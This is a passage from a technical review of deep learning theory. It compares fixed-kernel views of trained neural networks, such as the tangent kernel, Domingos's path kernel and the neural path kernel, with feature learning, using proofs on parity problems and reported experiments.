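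Yang and Hu prove this dichotomy for two activation functions, tanh and a smooth version of the ReLU, and for training times that do not grow with width. The dichotomy fails for a two-layer linear network in which only the first layer trains. The features of that network change while its kernel stays fixed, as in the two-input network described earlier.

The dichotomy also affects what one must know to predict training. With a fixed kernel, the next step depends only on the kernel, the data and the network's current outputs, so the network's internal state is irrelevant. Yang and Hu give an example in which this fails. A freshly initialised network in the μP limit outputs zero for every input, and so does a network whose ReLUs are all stuck off. A training step changes the first network's function but not the second's.

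The experiments used two tasks that depend heavily on learned features. In Word2Vec, a network learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it in text, and is tested on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" In the other task, a network classifies handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection after seeing only a few examples of each. The infinitely wide feature-learning network did better on both tasks than the tangent kernel and finite networks, though the finite networks approached its performance as they got wider. When the Word2Vec results for American cities and states were plotted, the kernel's points were arranged essentially at random, while the feature-learning network's points separated the cities from the states.

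These results show that infinitely wide networks can learn features and that a fixed kernel does poorly on tasks that reuse representations, but they don't show that the new limit can be calculated for a modern network. The experiments relied on a shortcut for linear networks with one hidden layer, whose infinite version is equivalent to a small finite network. For nonlinear networks, the computation needed to find the limit exactly grows extremely fast with the number of training steps.

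μP has nevertheless been useful in practice. Simon and colleagues describe how engineers use it to find a good learning rate on a small model and apply the same rate to a large one. In transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant across widths under μP and fell with width under the default scaling. They add that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at the widths people actually use.

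### A proof that features save examples

The experiments don't show whether a better fixed kernel might have done as well. That question has been settled for at least one kind of task, parity problems. Simon, Dickens and colleagues derived a lower bound that covers only some kernels, but a simpler argument covers every fixed kernel.

Suppose an input is 30 bits, each +1 or −1, and the target is the product of three of them. The three bits are not known in advance, so there are (30 × 29 × 28)/6 = 4,060 possible targets. Any two different targets are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero over all inputs, because at least one bit appears in only one of them.

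A kernel machine with 406 training examples predicts with a weighted sum of 406 functions, k(x, x₁) to k(x, x₄₀₆). The labels affect the weights, but the functions themselves are fixed as soon as the kernel and the inputs are. Every possible prediction therefore lies in one space of at most 406 dimensions. Let u₁, …, u_m be orthogonal functions of unit size that span this space, so that m is at most 406. The share of a parity φ that the best prediction can capture is Σⱼ⟨φ, uⱼ⟩², where the angle brackets denote the average of the product over all inputs. Adding this up over all the parities gives

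Σ_φ Σⱼ ⟨φ, uⱼ⟩² = Σⱼ Σ_φ ⟨φ, uⱼ⟩² ≤ m ≤ 406.

The first inequality holds because the squared components of uⱼ along orthogonal directions add up to at most its squared length, which is 1. The total over all 4,060 parities is at most 406, so the average per parity is at most 0.1. The mean squared error, averaged over the parities, is therefore at least 0.9, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

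*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) shows that, to guarantee a mean squared error of at most ε on every parity of k bits out of d, a kernel method needs at least (1 − ε) times as many examples as there are such parities. For parities of 3 bits out of 30 and ε = 0.1, that is 3,654 examples. The bound holds even if the learner may choose its training inputs in advance. Other methods could then identify the parity from 31 examples, using the input whose bits are all +1 and the 30 inputs that differ from it in one bit, because the label changes exactly when the flipped bit is one of the three in the parity. A fixed kernel given the same 31 examples captures on average less than 1 per cent of the parity.

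The problem is also hard for networks when the inputs are random. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) explains that no single bit, and no combination of fewer than k bits, gives any information about the answer, so the data look like noise until the learner has found the whole set of k bits. In principle, a number of examples proportional to k log d is enough to find the set, but no known method that tolerates noise is much faster than trying every possible set.

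Gradient descent still does better than a fixed kernel. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) prove that a two-layer network can learn a k-bit parity from about dᵏ⁻¹ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, when trained with a form of gradient descent that keeps only the sign of each gradient. For three bits, the number of examples required grows as d², compared with d³ for a fixed kernel. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) adds experiments in which many kinds of network solved the problem in close to the fewest steps possible for gradient descent. Some of these networks were very small, and the theory covers a single unit with a sine-wave activation. No fixed kernel of comparable size can represent all the sparse parities well, so these networks must have found the relevant bits during training.

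The gap becomes much larger than a factor of d when some of the data reveal which bits matter. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) describes a result by Daniely and Malach in which part of the data comes from such a distribution. Gradient descent on a two-layer network of moderate size then learns the parity to a small error, while kernel methods whose dimension and weights grow only polynomially with the number of bits cannot reduce their loss below a third of its starting value.

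Kernel methods can also need far more examples than a trained network when the target is built up in stages. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) considers functions that are themselves deep networks with L layers. A trained network can learn them to a very small error from a polynomial number of examples. For at least 99 per cent of these functions, a kernel method needs more than (d choose 2ᴸ⁻¹)/1000 examples, where d is the number of inputs. With four layers and 100 inputs, that is about 186 million examples.

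All of these proofs compare a kernel chosen before the labels are known with a network that adapts to them. Someone who already knew the relevant bits could design a kernel that learned the task from very few examples. By learning features, the network in effect acquires a kernel that suits the task. The proofs do not establish how much this helps on ordinary data, since photographs and sentences, unlike random parities, usually contain useful hints at every level of detail.

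### The case that the optimiser matters more

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, disputes that missing features explain the weak performance of infinite-width models. An infinitely wide layer already contains every possible feature, so it can select features without learning them. If ordinary training would move a group of units from one weight setting to another nearby, lowering the output weights of units at the old setting and raising those of units at the new one has the same effect on the output. Sernau proves that such changes to the output weights can replace any change to the hidden features, provided that the random start puts some units at every possible setting.

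On this account, the optimiser is a likelier cause. The usual kernel describes plain gradient descent, while practitioners mostly use Adam or a similar optimiser. Adam cannot be expressed directly as a kernel because it keeps a running record of squared gradients for every weight. Sernau's variant, ADAM*, averages that record over the hidden units, which makes it possible to derive a formula in terms of kernel similarities.

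In a six-layer transformer trained on a large collection of web text, Sernau replaced the fully connected blocks with kernel models of the same width and compared the final losses. The standard kernel did worse than an ordinary block whose first layer of weights was frozen. Neither learns features, so feature learning can't explain the difference. The ADAM* kernel's loss stayed close to the frozen block's across a wide range of widths. Sernau expects this kernel to match a fully trained block at infinite width, but left that comparison to future work.

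This is good evidence that comparisons between kernels and networks should use similar optimisers, but weaker evidence that features do not matter, partly because Sernau's kernel leaves out part of the tangent kernel. Sernau freezes the hidden weights on the grounds that they hardly move in the limit. But their tiny movements add up in the output, and in the one-hidden-layer ReLU network described earlier they contribute half of the kernel. The experiment therefore tests a more restricted model than the one Jacot and colleagues analysed.

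The parity bound also applies to ADAM*. Its predictions are still weighted sums of kernel similarities to the training examples, so 406 examples confine them to 406 dimensions, however the optimiser sets the weights. Sernau's theorem shows that suitable output weights exist, but not that a few examples are enough to find them, and for parities they are not enough. The optimiser probably explains some of the shortfall seen in practice, but it cannot explain the shortfall on parities.

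### Why learned algorithms resemble the data

Finding three relevant bits is a simple kind of feature learning, and interpretability researchers have found networks that learn much more. A network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello represents the state of the board internally, and editing that representation changes which moves it predicts. Small networks trained on modular addition learn a recognisable algorithm for it. Some critics therefore complain more broadly that theories of training rarely explain why the structure inside a trained network so often mirrors the structure of whatever produced the data.

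A fixed kernel cannot explain the Othello result, because units that detect the state of a board would be vanishingly rare in a random network and training would not make them more common. In Yang and Hu's limit they could become common, but the general theory gives no reason to expect it. Some critics also doubt that this limit can describe circuits, in which particular units work together. The limit treats the units in a layer as roughly independent draws from one distribution, so a rule such as "at most two of these units are active at once" is hard to represent. Others reply that a population of suitable detectors would be enough to make the board state readable, even if the units were independent, and the disagreement is unresolved.

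Defenders of the mathematical approach think critics expect a single theory to explain both which solutions gradient descent tends to find and why those solutions suit the real world. In their view, a theory of training can explain the first and leave the second to other work. They also think the fixed kernel is useful as a baseline. If a network gets certain examples right and its kernel gets them wrong, those examples are a good place to look for learned features.

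In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon and colleagues propose a division of labour along these lines. They compare the theory of training to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. The theory of training makes quantitative predictions, while mechanistic interpretability deals with meaning but is still largely qualitative and depends on human judgement.

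Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's activations, and that each feature is active on only a small fraction of inputs. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold and explain how the network's mechanisms form. Interpretability research would in turn give theorists specific findings to explain. It has already done so with induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text, and with the wave-like features that networks learn for arithmetic.

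The proposal depends on progress on problems that Simon and colleagues list as open. Much of the existing theory assumes highly simplified data, so it cannot yet connect a learned mechanism to the structure of language or images. Researchers also still disagree about what counts as a feature. Yang and Hu's condition is that activations change by an amount that does not vanish as width grows. One can check this without knowing what any unit represents, which is what an interpretability researcher most wants to find out.

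## The view that a trained network is a comparison with its training examples

If the tangent kernel changes during training, its value at any one moment cannot explain the finished network. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, therefore sums the kernel over all of training. In the resulting formula, a trained network's output is its starting output plus one term for each training example. The formula requires gradient descent with very small steps, but not infinite width or lazy training. Domingos concludes that deep networks, like other kernel machines, memorise their training data and process new inputs by comparing them with it.

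### The theorem

The derivation starts from the earlier equation for how gradient flow moves an output. For the input x whose prediction one wants to explain, called the query, it is

df(x)/dt = −Σ_i ℓ_i(t) K_t(x, x_i),

where K_t is the tangent kernel at time t and ℓ_i is the slope of the loss on example i, which for squared loss is simply the error. Adding up these changes from the start of training to the end gives

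f_T(x) = f_0(x) − Σ_i ∫ ℓ_i(t) K_t(x, x_i) dt.

Each term of the sum, with its minus sign, is one training example's credit for the prediction. To give the formula the shape of a kernel machine, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel,

P(x, x_i) = ∫ K_t(x, x_i) dt.

This is the tangent kernel added up along the route that the parameters take in training. (The neural path kernel, despite its name, is a different object, which compares routes through the network's units.) The formula becomes

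f_T(x) = b + Σ_i a_i P(x, x_i).

Here b is the starting output f_0(x), and a_i is the negative of the average slope of the loss on example i, with each moment of training weighted by K_t(x, x_i).

The network f(x) = abx gives a simple example of these credits. Suppose it starts from a = b = 1 and is trained on the single example x = 1 with target 4, and the query is x = 2. Training raises the slope s = ab from 1 to 4, so the output at the query rises from 2 to 8. The tangent kernel between the query and the example is 4s and the error is s − 4, so the output at the query rises at the rate 4s(4 − s), twice as fast as the slope. The formula credits the total increase of 6 to the one example. Starting from a = 100 and b = 0.01 also gives a credit of 6, so the credit does not show how the two networks' hidden units differ.

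The credit an example receives is more stable than its division into weight and similarity. When 1 per cent of the initial error remains, the path kernel between the query and the example is 9.2 and the weight is 0.64. When 0.01 per cent remains, the path kernel has doubled to 18.4 and the weight has fallen to 0.33, though the prediction has barely changed. The path kernel keeps growing for as long as training continues because the tangent kernel does not fall to zero with the error.

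### Two conclusions

Domingos draws one conclusion about weights and another about representations. The first is that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, which makes them interpretable. There is an exact statement behind this. Under gradient flow, the change in the parameters is

θ_T − θ_0 = −Σ_i ∫ ℓ_i(t) ∇f_t(x_i) dt,

a sum with one term per example. But the finished weights contain only the total. A weight that has risen by 1 might owe 3 to one example and −2 to another, or 0.5 to each, and nobody can tell which from the weight itself. Recovering the separate terms takes saved copies of the network from throughout training and a fresh calculation of every example's gradient on each copy.

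Second, Domingos doubts the common belief that deep learning succeeds because it discovers new representations of data. In his account, a trained network is a kernel machine, and much of the knowledge in its kernel comes from the designer's choice of architecture. Guo, He and Morel (2026) express the same idea in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, where gradient descent selects features from a space that the architecture has already fixed.

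Both conclusions depend on how much the theorem's form really establishes.

### Weights that change with the query

In a kernel machine, the weights and the constant must be the same for every input, but in Domingos's formula both can change with the input. The constant is the model's output before training, which for the model abx is 2 at x = 2 and 5 at x = 5. The weights vary because each is an average that depends on when during training the input and the training example were similar.

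Suppose training has two stages of length 1, and the slope of the loss on some example is −3 in the first and −1 in the second. Three queries have different tangent kernel values with that example:

| | kernel, stage 1 | kernel, stage 2 | path kernel | credit | weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| query A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| query B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| query C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | none |

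The example has weight 2 for query A and 1.5 for query B. The weight is lower for B because B resembled the example most when little error was left to correct. For query C, the path kernel is zero but the credit is nonzero, so no weight can make the formula true.

Domingos's weights depend on the query, which matters for interpretability. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) describes an explanation by examples as the product of a training example's global importance, which is the same for every query, and its similarity to the query. Domingos's weights provide no such global importance. Also, if both the weights and the constant b(x) can depend on the query, any function f fits Domingos's form with b(x) = f(x) and every weight zero. Any information about the network therefore comes entirely from how the weights are calculated.

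In *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, a 2024 lecture in Lisbon, Domingos replies that the coefficients depend on the query "only through kernels". That is true, and it means the coefficients are not arbitrary, but it does not make them constant. The slides also offer an alternative that moves the slope of the loss inside the kernel and makes every coefficient −1, but the new function is not symmetric. If two training examples have a tangent kernel of 1 with each other in both stages, and the slopes of the loss add up to −4 on one and −10 on the other, the similarity between them is −4 or −10, depending on which is the query.

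*Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) settles on the weaker but exactly correct claim that the network's rate of change is a kernel machine. At any instant, the weights are −ℓ_i for every query, the constant is zero and the kernel is K_t. The finished network is the accumulated output of many such machines, each with its own kernel. Sutherland likewise recommends using the empirical tangent kernel to understand what happens locally during training, even where the kernel changes too much to describe training as a whole.

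### What the kernel showed on small tasks

Courtois and colleagues also tried using the kernel to understand trained networks. They took the tangent kernel at the end of training, rescaled it so that every input has similarity 1 with itself, and looked at which training points were most similar to a query.

In the first test, a small three-layer network classified 1,024 points in the plane as lying on a circle of radius 1 or in a disc of radius 0.5. It got every point right, with a boundary at a radius of about 0.75, and a query point's nearest neighbours under the kernel were much the same as its nearest neighbours in the plane. In the second test, a straight line separated the classes. The network got 99.8 per cent of the points right, and most of a query point's nearest neighbours under the kernel shared its class.

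A linear classifier given only the tangent features also separated the circle from the disc perfectly. Courtois and colleagues show that this follows from the network's accuracy, so it is not in itself evidence that training has organised those features. The gradient of the network's output with respect to the last layer's weights is the list of activations feeding that layer. The output is therefore a weighted sum of tangent features, and if the network separates the classes, some linear classifier on those features can too. The same caution applies to a similar test that Guo and colleagues present as support for their theory.

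The harder task was to fill in a shape from its outline. A simple rule for doing this is to move along each row of pixels and colour a pixel if the number of outline pixels passed so far is odd. Courtois and colleagues trained a U-Net, a common type of image network, on 10,000 outlines. Its filled shapes had a 99.8 per cent overlap with the correct ones (the shared area divided by the combined area). On a much more convoluted shape the overlap fell to 51 per cent, so the network had not learned the rule. Courtois and colleagues take this as support for Domingos's view, because a network that works by comparing inputs with its training examples should fail on inputs unlike any of them.

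Another of their results is hard to reconcile with that reading. They designed a convolutional network whose structure can carry out the counting rule on a single row of 128 pixels. The network learned the rule when its layers were at least four times as wide as the rule requires. After training on rows with 10 outline pixels, it had an error of 10⁻⁷ on rows with 20. Narrower versions failed unless they started very close to the right weights, and enlarging one of the filters also made training fail. Versions with extra layers learned an approximation, whose error grew from 10⁻⁴ on rows with four outline pixels to 10⁻² on rows with 20.

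A formula that applies to every model trained by gradient descent applies both to networks that learned the rule and to networks that didn't, so it cannot explain the difference. Kernel machines can also extrapolate. Linear regression trained from zero initial weights is exactly a kernel machine, and if the true relationship is a straight line, its predictions are right at any distance from the data.

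The formula can explain some specific failures. Guo and colleagues trained six ReLU units to fit the line y = 2x + 1 on inputs from 0 to 1.98, with one unit initially set to switch on only for inputs above 2. That unit was off for every training example, so it contributed nothing to any example's gradient and training never adjusted it. Above 2 it switched on and distorted the output. The test error stayed higher than in a network whose units all switched on within the training range.

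The U-Net was too large for Courtois and colleagues to calculate its kernel, so they turned to a smaller problem. The input is a row of 64 positions with exactly two ones, and the task is to decide whether position 32 lies between them. There are 2,016 possible inputs. The network trained on 1,024 of them and classified all 2,016 correctly.

A two-dimensional map of the tangent features showed three groups: inputs with both ones on the left, inputs with both on the right, and inputs with one on either side. These groups summarise the task sensibly, and they led the researchers to suspect, correctly, that the network had solved it. The similarity scores were less helpful, because they were highest between inputs that share exactly one of their two positions, and such inputs can have opposite correct answers. For example, ones at 10 and 40 lie on either side of position 32, while ones at 10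 and 20 do not. Courtois and colleagues report that beyond this pattern it was very hard to work out from the kernel how the network separated the classes, even though the network was tiny and behaved perfectly.

### An exact version for finite steps

In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) set out to show that networks trained in steps of ordinary size can meet the strict definition of a kernel machine. Such steps create another problem, because the query's gradient changes as the parameters move.

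Suppose the model abx takes one gradient step from a = b = 1 on the example x = 1 with target 4, at a learning rate of 0.1. The error is −3, so both weights rise to 1.3 and the output at x = 1 rises from 1 to 1.69. The tangent kernel at the start of the step is 2, which predicts a rise of 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6 instead of the actual 0.69. Bell and colleagues correct this by averaging the query's gradient along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. They keep the training example's gradient at its starting value, because that value determined the step. Here the average is (1.15, 1.15), and its inner product with the example's gradient (1, 1) is 2.3. The predicted rise is then 0.1 × 3 × 2.3 = 0.69, which is exactly the actual rise.

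Queries and training examples are now treated differently, which could break the symmetry that a kernel must have. Bell and colleagues restore it by giving each input a hidden tag that marks it as a training copy or a test copy. A training copy's features are always gradients at the start of a step, and a test copy's are gradients along the step. The score for a pair is then an ordinary inner product, so the order of the two inputs doesn't matter. However, the same image can have different scores as a training copy and as a test copy, so the kernel can jump at the training points. The jump shrinks as the steps get smaller.

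This construction gives one kernel machine per training step. Over the whole of training, example i contributes Σ_s a_{i,s} K_s(x, x_i), where s counts the steps. If the weight a_{i,s} is the same at every step, it can move outside the sum, leaving a sum of kernels, which is itself a kernel. If the weight varies, the sum generally can't be factored this way, which is why the three queries in the table needed different weights. The weight is the slope of the loss times a constant, so factoring it out requires the slope to stay the same throughout training. Under squared loss the slope changes, because it is proportional to the error, which shrinks during training.

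Classification can avoid this problem. A classifier usually ends with a softmax, which converts its scores into probabilities. Bell and colleagues treat the softmax and the logarithm that follows it as the network's last layer rather than part of the loss. The outputs are then log-probabilities, and the standard loss on an example is minus the output for the correct class. The slope of this loss is −1 for that output and 0 for the others throughout training. The starting output must also be constant, so they set the last layer of weights to zero, which gives every class the same initial probability. With several classes, the similarity between two inputs is a table with an entry for each pair of classes.

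The error still shrinks during training, but this now affects the kernel instead of the weights. With two classes, the gradient of the correct class's log-probability is (1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two scores, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The factor (1 − p) is 0.5 when both classes are equally probable and 0.01 when p is 0.99. The usual division includes this factor in the loss, where it would make the weights vary, but the exact path kernel includes it in the features. The weights then contain little more than the labels, and the kernel contains the rest of the training history.

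The tags make the strict definition easier to satisfy than it looks. If training copies can have their own features, the slope of the loss could go into those features under squared loss too, and the kernel would again be symmetric with constant weights. In fact, any function f becomes a kernel machine if a query's only feature is the number f(x), a training copy's only feature is 1, and each of the N weights is 1/N. The exact path kernel is informative because its features are gradients the network had during training.

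On a three-class problem in 100 dimensions, Bell and colleagues reproduced a network's outputs from comparisons with its training examples, to the limit of the computer's precision. On MNIST, they had to average the query's gradient over 200 points per training step to get an accurate match. Using only the gradient at the start of each step, as earlier versions of the path kernel do, gave a poor match. Ordinary training steps are therefore too large for Domingos's small-step formula to be accurate on such a network.

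Bell and colleagues also point out that the kernel is not unique. A route between the same two parameter settings that changes the parameters one at a time is as valid as the straight line and gives the same outputs. But it can divide the credit among the examples differently, so even an exact division is partly a matter of convention. Separate experiments are needed to test whether such credits predict what happens when someone removes an example.

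Later work has extended the sum over training examples to more cases, but without keeping the strict kernel form. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) drops the condition on the slope of the loss and obtains an exact sum that is no longer strictly a kernel. Guo and colleagues derive versions for random batches of data and for optimisers such as Adam, which Courtois and colleagues had needed for rows with more than two ones but could not analyse. With momentum, an example's gradient still counts after its own step, but its weight decays exponentially. With Adam, parameters whose recent gradients were large also count for less. These formulas describe the average output over random choices of batches, up to an error that shrinks as the learning rate does, and the proofs do not cover ReLU networks in general.

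### A kernel that contains the training history

Domingos's second conclusion, that networks do not discover representations, depends on where the kernel comes from, not just on the existence of a formula.

Incudini, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *The Quantum Path Kernel*, interpret the path kernel in the opposite way. In their view, the tangent kernel at each moment of training is one representation of the data, and the path kernel averages these representations, so it includes whatever features the model has learned. They tested this on a noisy version of two-bit parity, using simulated quantum neural networks, whose adjustable parts are operations on quantum bits. They trained each network, calculated its path kernel and its tangent kernel, and gave both to a standard kernel classifier. With little noise and deeper circuits, the path kernel did better on unseen data. This is slight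 evidence, since each dataset had only 32 points and the comparison used three runs, but one would expect this result from a kernel built from a model already trained on the labels.

Experiments on ordinary networks also show that the kernel gains structure during training. Guo and colleagues calculated tangent kernel similarities among 100 images from MNIST and among 100 from CIFAR-10, with ten images per class. The scores were mixed across classes before training, but afterwards they were high within each class and close to zero between classes. When the network trained only on the digits 0 to 4, the tangent features of those digits formed separate clusters, but those of 5 to 9 did not. Bell and colleagues found that most of the contributions to their kernel's predictions reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation rather than the special importance of particular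 examples, which makes it harder to explain a prediction by pointing to a few training images.

The path kernel therefore depends on representation learning, because training the network produces the similarities that the kernel measures. A kernel chosen before training can be a poor substitute, as with parities. Sutherland describes a proof by Yehudai and Shamir that, roughly, kernel methods need a number of examples exponential in the input's dimension to learn a single ReLU unit, while gradient descent needs only a polynomial number. Domingos's formula also applies to the trained unit (apart from the kink in the ReLU, which breaks the formula's smoothness assumption), but its kernel can be computed only after training.

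The best defence of Domingos is that training is a form of selection, since the architecture determines which gradients are possible and gradient descent can only combine those. But if a network can represent every parity of three bits out of 30, its possible gradients include ones suited to each of the 4,060 targets. Domingos's opponents use "learning a feature" to mean choosing the right three bits from the data. Calling this selection does not explain how gradient descent makes the choice, and the definition of the path kernel already assumes that choice.

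## The view that a ReLU network's learning is stored in its gates

In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) argue that almost everything a ReLU network learns is stored in which units each input switches on or off. Their neural path kernel requires only a single snapshot of the network, unlike Domingos's path kernel.

### A network as a sum over paths

A ReLU unit multiplies its summed input by a gate, which is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A path starts at one of the input numbers, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. It is active if every gate along it is 1. In a network without bias terms, each active path contributes its input number times the product of its weights, and the output is the sum of these contributions.

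Lakshminarayanan and Singh divide each contribution into two factors. The path feature is the input number if the path is active and 0 otherwise, and the path value is the product of the path's weights. The output is then

f(x) = Σ_p φ_p(x) v_p,

where φ_p(x) is the feature of path p and v_p is its value.

A network with two inputs, three units (A, B and C) in the first hidden layer and two (D and E) in the second has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 paths. Suppose the input x = (1, 0) switches on A, B and D. The weights from the first input to A and B are 1 and 2, the weights from A and B to D are both 1, and the weight from D to the output is 2. The path through A and D contributes 1 × (1 × 1 × 2) = 2, and the path through B and D contributes 1 × (2 × 1 × 2) = 4, so the output is 6. The paths from the second input contribute nothing because that input is 0.

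The rewriting is exact, and it makes some limits of these networks easy to see. The earlier paper *Deep Gated Networks* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) points out that a ReLU network without bias terms cannot learn to output 1 for some input and −1 for twice that input. Doubling the input leaves every gate unchanged, so it doubles every path feature and therefore the output.

### Counting the paths that two inputs share

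The neural path kernel, or NPK, is the inner product of two inputs' path features. A path adds to it only if it is active for both. In a fully connected network, the same number of shared active paths starts from each input number, so the NPK is the inner product of the two inputs times that number. Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, draw attention to a simpler form. In each layer, a shared path can pass through any unit that is active for both inputs, so the number of shared paths is a product of one count per layer:

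NPK(x, x′) = (x · x′) × m₁ × m₂ × … × m_L,

where m₁ is the number of units in the first hidden layer that are active for both inputs, and so on up to the last hidden layer, L.

Suppose a second input, x′ = (0.5, 1), switches on all five units of the example network. It shares two active units with x in the first layer (A and B) and one in the second (D). The inner product of the inputs is 0.5, so their NPK is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1.

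Because the counts multiply, differences between inputs grow with depth. If two inputs share half of their active units in every layer, they share an eighth of their active paths after three layers and 1/128 after seven. Lakshminarayanan and Singh use this to explain why adding layers can speed up training. They trained networks with random gates to memorise 200 random numbers. With half of the gates on, the expected kernel's largest eigenvalue is about 30 times its smallest for three hidden layers but only 2.6 times for seven, so the deeper network learns the slowest patterns at closer to the speed of the fastest. But at a fixed width, the actual kernel differs more from the expected one as depth increases. At width 25, adding layers sped up training up to seven hidden layers and slowed it beyond that, while at width 500 it helped up to eleven.

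### When the tangent kernel is a path kernel

The weights of an ordinary ReLU network both set the path values and determine which gates are on. To study these two roles separately, Lakshminarayanan and Singh use a deep gated network, which consists of two networks of the same shape. The gating network is an ordinary ReLU network that receives the input. Each unit in the weight network multiplies its summed input by the gate of the corresponding unit in the gating network, instead of applying a ReLU. The output comes from the weight network, so one can freeze the gating network, which fixes the gates for each input, and train only the weight network.

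Their main theorem concerns this frozen case. It assumes that each starting weight in the weight network is +σ or −σ with equal probability, that these weights are independent of one another and of the gates, and that σ shrinks as 1/√n for a network of width n. As the width grows to infinity, the weight network's tangent kernel at the start of training converges to

d σ^(2(d−1)) × NPK(x, x′),

where d is the number of layers of weights.

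Each output's gradient is a sum over paths, so the tangent kernel is a sum over pairs of paths. Changing one weight on a path changes the path's value in proportion to the product of the other d − 1 weights. When a path is paired with itself, that product is squared, which gives σ^(2(d−1)) for each of the path's d weights and d·σ^(2(d−1)) in total. When two different paths are paired, the products have random signs and average to zero. On average, the tangent kernel is therefore the constant d·σ^(2(d−1)) times the NPK, which sums the product of the two inputs' values at the start of each path that is active for both.

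Such a network should train like kernel regression with the NPK, according to the infinite-width theory described earlier. The theorem also applies to gates from a finite trained network if one copies each gate many times and supplies the copies to a much wider weight network.

The most doubtful assumption is that the gates are independent of the weights. In an ordinary ReLU network, a unit is on only when its summed input is positive, so its gate depends on its weights, and this changes the kernel. For two perpendicular inputs of length 1, the NPK is 0, however many active paths they share. The usual tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs gives the same inputs a similarity of 0.16, on a scale where each input has a similarity of 1 with itself. The two kernels differ because a unit that is on for both inputs has positive activations for both, and the products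 of positive activations cannot cancel.

A published NeurIPS review of *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) raised a similar objection, that the assumption does not match how people train ReLU networks. The reviewer also found it rather obvious that active subnetworks are fundamental, since they are what separates a ReLU network from a linear one. Lakshminarayanan and Singh give experimental evidence that the assumption does little harm. They froze random gates and started the weight network either from independent weights or from an exact copy of the gating network's weights, as in an ordinary network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.09 per cent with independent weights and 67.08 per cent with copied weights. The dependence therefore made no visible difference to accuracy on that task, even though it changes the kernel.

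### Freezing the gates of a trained network

In their main experiment, Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested how much a network's accuracy depends on learned gates. They trained a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, froze it as the gating network, and trained a new weight network from random starting weights. The new network classified 79.7 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 80.3 per cent for the original. With frozen gates from an untrained network, the figure was 67.1 per cent. All of the networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, so the choice of gates mainly affected accuracy on new images.

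Lakshminarayanan and Singh also saved the original network's gates after every ten passes through the training data, up to the sixtieth pass, and trained a new weight network with each set. Accuracy rose steadily from 72 per cent with the earliest gates to 79.4 per cent with the last. The infinite-width convolutional kernel's accuracy, about 77 per cent, is within this range. They conclude that learned gates explain why finite networks do better than the fixed kernel. Finite width alone cannot explain the improvement, because the finite network with random gates did worse than the kernel.

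The results were less clear in other set-ups. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the network above and for a version without the pooling step that averages each filter's responses over the whole image. The last column shows how far the learned gates closed the accuracy gap between random gates and an ordinary network.

| | random gates | learned gates | ordinary network | gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
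| with pooling, Adam | 67.1% | 79.7% | 80.3% | 95% |
| without pooling, Adam | 64.9% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 86% |
| without pooling, plain gradient descent | 58.9% | 63.1% | 67.0% | 51% |

"Almost all the information" is a fair description of the first row, but not of the last.

The NPK also improved with training. On a task with only the digits 4 and 7, Lakshminarayanan and Singh tracked a number that is small when the correct labels lie mostly along the kernel's leading eigenvectors. This number fell during training, so the paths that an image activated came to reflect whether it showed a 4 or a 7.

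A ReLU network, however, computes its gates from its weights for each input, so it is misleading to say that its learning is stored in the gates rather than the weights. The frozen-gate experiment keeps all of the trained hidden weights in the gating network. It shows that when those weights determine which units are on, a second set of weights can be trained from scratch to do the rest of the computation. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether learning gates might be ordinary feature learning under a different measure. After Lakshminarayanan and Singh responded, the reviewer credited the paper with showing that standard feature learning does not fully explain the difference between finite and infinite networks. But training the gates of an ordinary network also trains its hidden features, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two.

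A network can also learn features without changing any gates. The small network f(x) = b(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) introduced at the beginning has no ReLUs, so all of its paths are always active and its NPK never changes. Training still turned its hidden unit's weight vector towards the relevant input.

Even with fixed gates, training the weights of a finite network can do more than fit a fixed kernel. *Fixing the NTK* (2023) proves that finding the best finite network whose gates are set in advance is equivalent to learning a weighted combination of kernels and then doing kernel regression. Each kernel covers only the training examples for which a particular gate is on, and the data determine how much each kernel counts.

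How much learned gates matter also depends on the task. Lakshminarayanan and Singh describe earlier work by Fiat and colleagues, who suspected that ReLU networks succeed mainly by training their weights. Fiat and colleagues found that, in networks with one hidden layer, ordinary ReLUs did only marginally better than fixed random gates on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Lakshminarayanan and Singh's own digit networks gave a similar result, with about 96 per cent accuracy for random gates and 98 per cent for an ordinary network. *Deep Gated Networks* reports the opposite test, in which tuning only the gates gave a test accuracy of 56 per cent. A network can therefore learn a good deal through its gates alone, but training the weights still contributes substantially.

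### Constant inputs and shuffled layers

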